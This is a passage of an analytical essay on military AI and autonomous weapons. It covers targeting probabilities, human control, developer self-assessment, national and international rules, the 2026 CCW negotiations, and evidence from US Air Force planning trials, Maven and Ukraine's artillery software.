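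The probability may also be wrong. If the same drone flies to a region where only one truck in a hundred carries an SA-22, the same two sensor readings give odds of 200 to 99, or 67 per cent. Software that still assumes one in ten will display 96 per cent and, if its threshold is 95 per cent, allow the attack. An inspector would therefore have to check both where the developers got their figures and whether the software applies the threshold correctly.

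Proportionality requires commanders to weigh expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. Software can estimate how many people live near an SA-22, but it has no formula for how many civilian deaths destroying it would justify. Koch agrees that nobody can currently translate this principle into an algorithm, and sees no technical solution for such value judgments in sight. German constitutional law may also set a limit. The Federal Constitutional Court overturned a law allowing the military to shoot down hijacked airliners, and Koch tentatively reads the ruling as a ban on turning such decisions into algorithms.

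Rieks is more confident. He says engineers can program ethical considerations if ethicists give them clear criteria, and he wonders whether an algorithm that many experts have worked on might be better than one volatile person. But Koch's account of responsibility includes the willingness to act well when rules are missing or contradict each other, and an algorithm has the least guidance in those situations.

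Koch's practical proposal from 2022 is more modest and easier to defend. Software would check the simple rules first, show its reasons and leave the complex rules to a person. It could reject some illegal attacks but could not certify that the remaining attacks are legal. A green tick on the screen could easily mislead people into thinking an attack is legal, so the display should also list the rules that the software has not checked.

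### Explanations under time pressure

Explaining an AI's result can reveal errors that a percentage score does not show. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the arms company Hensoldt and another Fraunhofer institute, IOSB, describes a hypothetical submarine whose AI cannot decide whether a boat is military or civilian. A heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the AI shows that a harpoon raised the score for "military", but a person can see at once that this is a fishing boat.

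This case suits explanations well, because the mistake is visible and the crew has time to look. An SA-22 on an ordinary truck is harder. If the heat map marks a tube on the back of the truck, the user still has to judge whether it is a missile tube or a drainpipe, and the neat red patch may make the wrong answer more convincing. Koch calls full explainability an "unfulfillable promise". He hopes to make the software partly understandable and to give soldiers enough practice to develop a feel for it, much as a hunter learns to work with a dog without knowing what it is thinking.

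Time also limits how much a user can check. If a user needs twenty seconds to read the dialogue for each vehicle and the drone highlights twelve, checking all of them takes four minutes. The dialogue is optional, so a user in a hurry will probably skip it. Automation bias makes this more likely when the AI has usually been right.

According to Rieks, superiors will ask an operator who followed bad advice why someone so experienced trusted the machine, and will ask one who rejected good advice why nobody used such an expensive system. Rieks wants the AI's advice to come with a measure of its certainty, and wants the armed forces to treat the AI's mistakes as they treat human ones. He would let the machine work largely by itself, as long as a person can always override it.

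Rieks's own examples show that overriding automation can save lives or cause deaths. In 2009 a pilot landed an airliner on the Hudson River, a decision that Rieks thinks the aircraft's automation would almost certainly have rejected. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. Rieks says their anti-collision systems would have prevented the crash if an air traffic controller under enormous pressure had not intervened. The right to override is therefore most useful to someone with enough time and information to judge when to use it.

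### Moving decisions to before the mission

Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that when a system suddenly hands its operator an impossible decision, the operator becomes a scapegoat for bad design. Their solution combines "prior control", which people exercise before a moral problem arises, with "real-time control", which they exercise during it. Prior control gives people more time but less information about what they will face, so Van Diggelen and colleagues want them to make as many decisions as possible in advance and leave room for late changes.

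Before a mission, an officer can forbid a surveillance drone to fly low over civilians, and the drone then follows the rule by itself. If it finds a crowd around the building it is supposed to inspect, the operator can take over and decide whether the inspection matters more than the people's privacy. The operator then has to judge only this unusual case, not every change of course.

Prior control can also limit where a weapon works automatically. The Dutch Goalkeeper, a naval gun for shooting down missiles, fires by itself only in open waters, where its targets are easy to recognize and falling debris does less harm. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest similar limits for armed robots on land, such as allowing them on open battlefields and forbidding them in cities. If a machine is too dangerous and unpredictable, there may be no acceptable setting, which amounts to a ban.

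They tested part of their approach with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town with an unarmed robot dog and looked for victims of an explosion. Several soldiers said that human control was important but should not mean approving many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. These reactions support prior control and better information about the robot, but the trial was small and measured how much control the soldiers felt they had, not whether they made better decisions.

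The researchers propose that later tests also measure whether people had the expertise, time and information to decide well, and whether they still think afterwards that the team's decisions were right. The first measure would be particularly useful to an inspector, because an operator can feel in control even with only two seconds to decide.

### Developers as their own inspectors

The companies and institutes that build these systems have done much of the ethical work on them. Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE founded the expert panel on the responsible use of FCAS, which Airbus' *Fraunhofer FKIE Create Expert Panel on the Responsible Use of New Technologies* (2020) calls independent. Its members include government ministries, universities and foundations, so it draws on views from outside Airbus. But Airbus is also the main German contractor, and it paid Fraunhofer FKIE to help build the demonstrator.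 Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence* says the goal is to lay the foundations for the later certification and ethical approval of FCAS.

Airbus also assessed eight planned uses of AI in FCAS itself, using a European Union checklist for trustworthy AI, according to FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021). In GhostPlay, Hofstetter is both the value lead and a co-managing director of 21strategies, the company cited as the source of the officers' interviews. A value lead is supposed to hold back personal opinions, but the method also requires the manufacturer's economic interests to influence the priorities. That may be reasonable for a product like a washing machine, but it could lower the priority of an expensive safeguard on a weapon.

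Developers can reasonably reply that someone has to do this work early and only they know the system well enough. An outside inspector who arrives when an aircraft is finished can reject it but can hardly redesign it. Roberson and colleagues make this point about the legal reviews that states must carry out for new weapons. These reviews usually come late in the purchasing process.

This is a reason to let developers write the first assessment, but not to let them approve it. Koch himself calls for tests in simulation and real life, and for objective audits by third parties, possibly certification authorities. The auditors would need their own test data, since a developer who knows the test can tune the software to pass it. They would also need access to secret rules of engagement, so they would probably have to work for the state or hold its security clearances.

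Rieks would like to copy civil aviation, where manufacturers must show that critical parts are extremely unlikely to fail and insurance covers the remaining risk. But an aircraft part does roughly the same job on every flight, while an enemy will keep changing the trucks, decoys and radio signals that a military AI has to recognize. Rieks says that networks of people and several connected systems are harder to approve in this way, and that "we're not there yet".

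## The case for legal limits, and the rules states have adopted

The case for law starts from the fact that a ministry under pressure can change its own safeguards. Engineers can build a dialogue that makes an operator check each target, and an army can train officers to use it, but the ministry can change both the dialogue and the training. An outside inspector also needs a rule to judge a weapon by.

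Suppose the drone that looks for SA-22s leaves the factory with a threshold of 95 per cent and needs a person's approval for every attack. Two months into a war, jamming keeps cutting the radio links, so an official orders a software update that lowers the threshold to 80 per cent and lets the drone attack by itself when the link fails. The ethical assessment still describes the old version, and the officer who launches the drone may not know that anything has changed. A law fixing the human role would bind the official as well as the officer, and it would take longer to change than the software.

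Law can also protect people who want to take their time. In the earlier calculation, a headquarters cut the time for checking, legal review and decision from 22 minutes to 2 through a series of steps that each seemed reasonable. An officer who insists on ten minutes when every other headquarters takes two will look like an obstacle, but if the law requires a proper review, the officer can point to it.

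Training helps only in armies that want it. Baudissin wrote for the forces of a democracy, but manufacturers also sell to governments that have no interest in a soldier's conscience. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that armed groups and criminals could get autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. Criminals would ignore a ban, but the companies that make and export the weapons would find that harder.

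The German political scientist Frank Sauer also gives a moral reason for limits in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, an essay from about 2022. He argues that leaving killing to machines on a broad scale treats people as objects, including enemy soldiers whom the law of war allows an army to kill. It may make no difference to the dead whether a person or an algorithm chose them, but a society that no longer has these deaths on its conscience risks giving up basic values. This argument would hold even if the machine never made a mistake. Its weak point is that mines and artillery have long killed people whom nobody picked out individually, though many states eventually banned anti-personnel mines.

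The main reply is that international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. At a UN meeting in September 2026, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Grünwald and Kehl report that the United States has argued that less human involvement can even be desirable, because autonomous functions may be faster and more precise.

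Existing law forbids the worst cases, such as a weapon that cannot distinguish a tank from a school bus. But it mostly sets standards for the attack and doesn't specify how much the person who launches the weapon must know about where, when and what it will strike. So one army might require a live picture of the target, while another accepts a day-old map. Austria warned the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

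### Sauer's three theses

Sauer thought it pointless for Germany to wait for the UN. He wanted Germany to adopt national rules first and then argue for them abroad. He did not want to abolish autonomy in weapons, which the Bundeswehr already uses in its Patriot air-defence missiles and on its frigates.

Sauer's first thesis is that experts already agree on what needs regulating. They had argued for years about where "automated" ends and "autonomous" begins, but he expects almost every future weapon to be able to select and attack targets at the push of a button, so a list of autonomous weapons would cover nearly everything. He proposes asking instead whether a human or a machine does each task, when and where. The drone in the example above illustrates this, because the update changed its legal character without changing any hardware.

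This was only partly right as a description of the debate. Diplomats kept negotiating a definition for four more years, and in September 2026 the American delegation called agreement on one a major advance.

According to the second thesis, the form of regulation is clear too. A state would require meaningful human control over all its weapons and give up those that cannot ensure it. It would also give up systems that target only people, for instance by recognizing faces, body heat or gait. Sauer takes human control to mean that people can foresee a weapon's effects and manage them at any time, and that investigators can trace those effects back to a person. It does not require someone to steer the weapon. The armed forces would then turn this requirement into detailed procedures for each situation.

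Sauer compares a frigate on the high seas, which defends itself automatically against hypersonic missiles, with an infantry unit in a city that uses loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find something to attack. The frigate's crew can keep control without approving each shot, but in the city he wants a person to select and engage every target. The "engagement box" that Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues recommended in 2026 might therefore meet his standard at sea but not in a city.

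The third thesis, that regulation brings no military disadvantage, is the most contested. Sauer grants that other countries may not restrict themselves. He thinks this hardly matters, because the Bundeswehr would not use autonomous weapons against people anyway and could use all others against military targets, as long as people kept control.

Some of this is true by assumption, since a state loses nothing by giving up a weapon it never wanted. The city case is harder. Suppose an infantry battalion launches 100 loitering munitions in a month and jamming cuts the link to 60 of them. A rule that a person must choose each target would waste those 60. If the software could choose instead, perhaps 42 would hit enemy vehicles and 18 would hit something else. The rule would therefore prevent 18 wrong hits, but a battalion losing ground might consider the loss of the other 42 a serious disadvantage.

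Sauer would answer that some of the 18 might be the battalion's own vehicles, and that a clever enemy can increase their number. He cites driverless cars that ran stop signs altered with a little reflective tape, and image software that misclassified turtles as rifles. Recognition software has improved since 2022, but deceiving it is still likely to cost less than building it. His thesis is convincing for ships and air defence, but on land against an enemy with good jammers, a safer claim is that the disadvantage is limited and worth accepting.

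### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons as well as those that target people. It considers a weapon unpredictable if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. A soldier who fires a rifle knows roughly where the bullet will go. In a paper for the general public, the ICRC (2026) argues that someone who releases an autonomous weapon may not know who or what it will strike, or when and where, and that AI makes this worse when it can respond differently to the same situation.

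The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains a draft of the ban on targeting people. The draft covers weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. It also covers any weapon whose stored target profile represents a person.

The main reason is that a soldier can stop being a lawful target within a second. A man who drops his rifle and raises his hands has surrendered, but software that detects a "person with rifle" may still identify him as one because both are in the same image. Wounded soldiers are just as hard to recognize. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations. It also fears that police forces would adopt them, although human rights law allows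 police to use force only as a last resort.

The draft would still allow an autonomous weapon to attack a tank with people inside, because the profile represents the vehicle. The moral argument about treating people as objects doesn't explain this difference well, since the crew also dies without anyone having chosen them. The practical argument explains it better, because a tank that is firing is easier to recognize as a lawful target than a man lying beside a rifle.

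Sauer's wording is also narrower than the ICRC's. He would give up systems directed *exclusively* at people, so a drone with one target profile for tanks and another for infantry might fall outside his rule. Under the ICRC's draft, the infantry profile alone would make the drone illegal.

For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants to limit targets to military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. If a commander sends out a weapon to attack such buses, the soldiers may have got off by the time it finds one, whereas a tank remains a military object. Armies could still attack the bus under this rule, but a person would have to select that particular bus.

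The proposal is close to how armies have mostly used autonomous weapons so far. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes weapons that fire at missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under supervision. It also describes a recent trend towards loosening those limits. The proposal would therefore add few restrictions for navies and air-defence crews, and would mainly affect the drones that armies are now developing for land warfare.

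### What meaningful human control would require

Grünwald and Kehl list three conditions that supporters of meaningful human control commonly set. The operator must have adequate information about the attack's aim, context and likely effects. A person must start the attack by a deliberate act. Those who planned and carried out the attack must be answerable for the results. The second condition is easy to meet, because switching on a weapon is a deliberate act. The information condition is much harder to meet if the weapon will fly for hours afterwards, so most practical proposals restrict what it can do in that time.

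A simple model with invented figures shows how these restrictions work together. A commander sends a drone to attack tanks. One civilian vehicle per square kilometre passes through the area each hour, and the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a tank. The expected number of wrongful attacks is then

area × duration × traffic × error rate.

If the drone searches four square kilometres for half an hour, it meets two civilian vehicles and can be expected to make one wrongful attack in every fifty missions. If it searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours, it meets 1,000 civilian vehicles and can be expected to attack ten of them. The software is equally good in both cases, but the expected number of wrongful attacks per mission is 500 times greater because the area is 25 times larger and the search lasts 20 times longer.

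A limit on target type reduces the error rate, since software confuses a warship with a fishing boat less often than a military truck with a delivery truck. A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage if the other assumptions turn out to be wrong, so a drone limited to three attacks cannot destroy ten civilian vehicles.

Duration also matters because the information behind the commander's decision gets older while the weapon is still searching. At noon the commander may know that a road is empty, but by six o'clock refugees may be using it. The commander would therefore have to look at the area again and renew the permission.

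The power to intervene requires a working link, enough time and someone with the authority to stop the attack. Since links fail, a rule must also specify what the weapon does when it loses contact. If it returns or shuts down, people keep control, but an enemy can stop the attack by jamming the link. If it carries on, people can no longer intervene or see what the weapon is doing. A military could allow weapons to carry on without a link at sea but forbid it in towns.

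A treaty can hardly prescribe a single limit, such as four square kilometres, for every weapon. It could require commanders to set and record each limit in advance, but a commander could still choose 100 square kilometres and ten hours. National rules would therefore have to set maximums for particular weapons and surroundings, much like the detailed procedures Sauer proposes.

The usual objection to legal limits is that compliance is hard to verify. As the Hudson article noted, a drone looks the same from outside whether or not its software waits for human approval. A state accused of breaking the rules would also hold the records that could prove it, and could withhold or alter them. A requirement for human approval is therefore a poor basis for trust between enemies.

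Verification is less of a problem for a state that wants to control its own forces, because a parliament, a court or a military inspector can compare the recorded limits with the flight data. Much of the law of war works without advance inspection. Nobody can check beforehand, for example, whether an army will spare its prisoners. Some rules are easier to check than others. An army that recovers an unexploded drone may be able to find out whether the drone's stored profiles include people, but the drone may contain no record of whether an operator had time to think.

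### What existing rules allow

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and does not necessarily include approving each attack. The directive also requires weapons to complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else to stop or request further instructions. The American rules therefore include limits like those in the model above, but let the commander choose the figures.

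The 2023 text requires senior officials to review and approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised systems, such as those that defend a ship or a base against incoming missiles, and lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. It does not prohibit any category of autonomous weapon outright.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy sets out six principles for all military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability, which matters most here, includes the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are political commitments and do not mention any particular target or weapon.

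Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The policy covers the weapon's whole life, so decisions made during design and testing can count. The rule is flexible enough for a frigate defending itself against missiles, but that flexibility also makes it hard to name a weapon that would clearly break it.

Germany has mostly relied on short political statements. Sauer notes that three successive coalition agreements rejected weapons beyond human control, but that the country still had no binding official strategy when he wrote. At the UN, Germany has worked with France on an approach that would prohibit some systems and regulate the others.

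China has called for a ban on a very narrow group of weapons. In papers from 2018 and 2022, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons by five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the process, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. A weapon seems to need all five to fall under the ban, so an off switch would be enough to make it acceptable.

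The differences become clearer if the wording is applied to specific weapons.

| Weapon | US directive | China's proposed ban | Sauer's rules for Germany | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frigate gun that fires at missiles while the crew supervises | Allowed, usually without senior review | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drone that attacks any tank in a small, empty area for half an hour | Allowed after senior review | Allowed | Allowed if people can foresee and manage its effects | Allowed within limits |
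| Drone that attacks buses thought to carry soldiers | Possible after senior review, if lawful | Allowed if someone can stop it | Doubtful, because a bus is not a military profile | Forbidden |
| Drone that attacks anyone carrying a rifle | Possible after senior review, if lawful | Allowed if someone can stop it | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Weapon that nobody can recall and that changes its own targets | Unlikely to pass review | Forbidden if it also kills indiscriminately | Forbidden | Forbidden |

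The American directive could therefore permit a weapon against people that Sauer and the ICRC would prohibit. China's wording would allow even more, though China is the only one of the three governments to frame its policy as a ban. The British rule would leave the bus and the rifle to case-by-case judgment. NATO's principles would count against the last weapon because nobody could switch it off, but they offer little guidance on the others.

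None of these texts has the force of a treaty. The directive binds American officers and officials and, unlike the British and German statements, requires a procedure that someone can check. But the Pentagon, which wrote the directive, can change it.

### Washington prepares for more autonomy

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish the new text. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a human starts each action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used earlier, people would move from in the loop to on the loop. According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may also require completely autonomous systems.

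A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing the present and the earlier statement was about the future. But the 2023 directive does not require the practice the official described. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems and that the armed forces need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide any.

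In June President Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. That set the deadline in early September. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, a July article by Tan (2026), favors limited changes, judging by its title.

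Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for working out the details (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command could concentrate expertise in testing and limiting autonomous weapons, but it would also have an institutional interest in using them.

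AI companies have tried to define the human role through their contracts. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on terms that allowed every lawful use. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended to keep a supplier out of defence work, and Anthropic went to court.

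Anthropic's competitor OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon and published part of the text, which bars the use of its AI to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI's clause would therefore become weaker if the Pentagon relaxed its directive, whereas Anthropic's condition would have stayed the same. The Pentagon can reasonably object that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how an army fights. That is also an argument for putting the limit in law, as is the fact that a contract binds only one supplier and the customer can look for another.

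### Two more years in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its final report on September 4, 2026. The report contains agreed elements for future rules but leaves open whether those rules should be binding. The elements include a description of the weapons, prohibitions based on existing law, a requirement for human judgment and control, measures to reduce risks, and provisions on accountability.

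States made concessions to get everyone to agree. In August the ICRC had supported a July draft as a basis for negotiation, but noted that it did not ban targeting people and no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature, as earlier versions had. It asked governments at least to keep the detailed measures on how people exercise control.

The group seems to have cut some of that detail in the final week. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. France said experts still had to discuss legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. The software update described at the start of this section would fall under these unresolved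 issues.

The American delegation praised the paragraphs on human judgment and wanted several more years of expert work. It also suggested that states voluntarily share how they apply the law to these weapons, and India made a similar proposal. Such exchanges could show which governments have serious procedures, though a state with something to hide would probably not take part.

The dispute then moved to the convention's review conference, held in Geneva from November 16 to 20. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules. Human Rights Watch and its partners wanted a mandate to complete the negotiations within a year. By August, 66 members of the convention had said they were ready to negotiate based on the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign. That is just over half of the members, but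 the forum decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough.

On November 21, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported. The experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). This goes a little further than their previous mandate, which was only to formulate elements of an instrument. But no state has promised to accept binding rules, and any member can block them again in 2028.

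Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but admitted that the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weak mandate. *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua relaying a Guardian report, described Russia as actively delaying the talks and the United States as unwilling to support binding rules. More than 100 states favoured a treaty. Ukraine was among those that supported or would accept a protocol, although it is fighting a war in which both sides depend on drones.

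The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 with 152 votes in favour. In October 2026 its disarmament committee approved another, in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument, according to the ICRC. These resolutions are not binding, but they show that a large majority of states would probably take part if negotiations moved elsewhere.

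Governments have moved weapons talks outside the convention before. They wrote the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions that way, after talks inside it had produced too little. Russia opposes such a move, as do South Africa and South Korea, which fear that separate forums would deepen divisions. A treaty without Russia, China and the United States would not cover many of the weapons it was meant to limit.

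Koch considers arms control in this field honourable but unrealistic. Recent events partly support his view. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all decided in 2025 to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined it. States are apparently less willing to keep such promises when a neighbour that might invade has not made them. About 160 states stayed in the treaty, but few of them face a comparable threat.

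His objection is much weaker against national rules. Germany would not need Russia's consent to ban the Bundeswehr from using drones that hunt people, and the ICRC's limits would still let a German frigate defend itself automatically. A national law could also cover decisions that no foreign inspector will see, such as who may change a drone's threshold during a war. A later parliament could repeal the law, but would have to do so in public.

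## Whether faster decisions win

The speed doctrine combines three claims: that software shortens a single step, such as planning a strike; that a shorter step shortens the whole decision cycle; and that the side with the shorter cycle wins. Evidence for the first claim doesn't prove the other two, though people often present it as if it proved the last. A headquarters may plan a strike in one minute instead of twenty and then wait two hours for an aircraft. A side may also complete every cycle faster than its enemy and still lose the war because it destroys things the enemy can do without.

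### Planning trials in Las Vegas

Some of the best public evidence on single steps comes from a series of two-week US Air Force trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each trial, software developers work beside air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft in combat, to build tools for one part of the managers' job.

In the second trial, in summer 2025, crews had to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six companies and one military team watched crews do this by hand, wrote software to help, and then compared crews with and without it. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds, offered thirty times as many options as people alone, and was about as accurate as they were.

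Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the trials, was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software took about eight seconds and the crews sixteen minutes, but that its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor on a day when clouds would hide the target. Claude thought two weeks had been too short to build in the necessary checks.

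The officers' figures do not agree. Claude's times make the software 120 times as fast as the crews, but *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, as saying "16-fold faster". Claude also counted ten options from the software and three from the crews, which is far fewer than thirty times as many. One figure may describe the software alone and another the crews using it.

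More options do not always help. Two of the companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about twenty problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds reviewing each one would need fifty minutes per problem, about three times as long as planning by hand. The tools ranked their solutions, so an officer would probably look at the first few and rely on the ranking.

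The third trial, in September 2025, was harder because crews had to build whole plans, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were workable, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article by the Air Force's public affairs staff. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were workable.

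This is an impressive result, but it compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, and Henley does not give the tools' average score. The result also does not show that the developers had fixed the problem with clouds. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced closed airfields and delays by hand. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted the trial with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms had made subtle errors.

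Checking also reduces the gain. If each attempt produces one plan, people need about 40 minutes for each workable plan (19 divided by 0.48), while the best tool needs about one. If an officer then spends three minutes checking every plan, whether a person or the software made it, the times rise to 46 and 4 minutes. The software's speed advantage falls from about 38 times to 11.

### What happens when the steps are joined

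In May 2026 an Air Force trial called MASH combined tools that recommended what effect to have on a target, matched weapons to that effect and built the supporting plan. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but finished five or six in that time with the tool (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The team's week of practice probably accounts for some of the improvement.

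| Trial | Task | People alone | With software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | Choose a weapon for a known target | 16 minutes | 8 seconds | Officially equal to people, though some plans ignored the weather |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build a full plan | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 48 per cent of people's plans workable, 97 per cent of the best tool's |
| MASH, May 2026 | Three steps together | 50 to 60 minutes per tasking | Five or six taskings in the same time | No published figure |

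The combined process became five or six times as fast, a much smaller gain than for the single step in DASH-2. Amdahl's law, used earlier for the headquarters calculation, predicts such a difference. If a tasking took 55 minutes before and 10 afterwards, and the software did its share of the work 16 times faster, that share must have taken about 48 of the original 55 minutes. The software cut those 48 minutes to three, and people still needed seven minutes for the rest.

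The trial covered only the planning. If an aircraft then needs 40 minutes to reach the target, the time from the start of planning to the strike falls from 95 minutes to 50, making the whole process about 1.9 times as fast. The second claim holds, but the speedup shrinks as the calculation includes more of the kill chain.

Air Force officers supplied all these figures, and most of them have a stake in the programme. In July 2026 Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis of MASH was still "ongoing", though he already saw a significant acceleration. In a later DASH trial, a Space Force officer led a joint crew and data was collected on workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. The workload data could show whether the software gives people time to think or just more to approve.

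### What Maven's figures measure

The Maven Smart System, built mainly by the American company Palantir, is the most important test of such software in war. It puts satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports on one map, marks possible targets, recommends aircraft or weapons for each and lets users order the strike. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes a Pentagon official who said staff previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

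The best-known figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the output of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. This comparison mainly measures labour, because an army can use the same software to produce the old output with fewer people or to attack more targets with the old staff. A smaller headquarters is useful in itself, since it is easier to hide and move. But the comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it does not show that each decision was faster or better.

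The stated goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. If twenty people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that, in tests, the corps' analysts identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. The software has changed since then, but the number of decisions per hour would not show whether it has become more accurate.

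The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, in an operation the Americans called Epic Fury. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) says the attack that day was nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. That would mean American forces hit more than 500 targets in a day in 2003, without Maven. A tenfold increase is therefore hard to believe, unless CSIS is counting only targets that the staff found and processed that day.

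The later pace also suggests that targeting software was not the main limit. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Al-Monitor (2026) reports a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. The software could presumably still propose targets as quickly as on the first day. More likely, the pace fell because planners had spent months preparing the first day's list, and afterwards the number of aircraft, missiles and worthwhile targets limited it. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

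The clearest gain in Iran came from a different tool. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations command, credited AI with cutting the time it takes to pass threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying five miles a minute covers 100 miles in 20 minutes, so under the old system it could be over a missile battery before the warning arrived. Conley said the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). All three claims fit together unusually well here, because passing on the warning was the slow step and the pilot could act on it at once.

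### Minutes and shells in Ukraine

Ukraine's artillery software, GIS Arta, is a similar case. A drone crew or observer marks a target, and the program assigns it to a suitable gun nearby. British newspapers reported in 2022 that the software cut the time from finding a target to firing from about twenty minutes to one minute. The figure came from people involved with the system, not from an independent trial.

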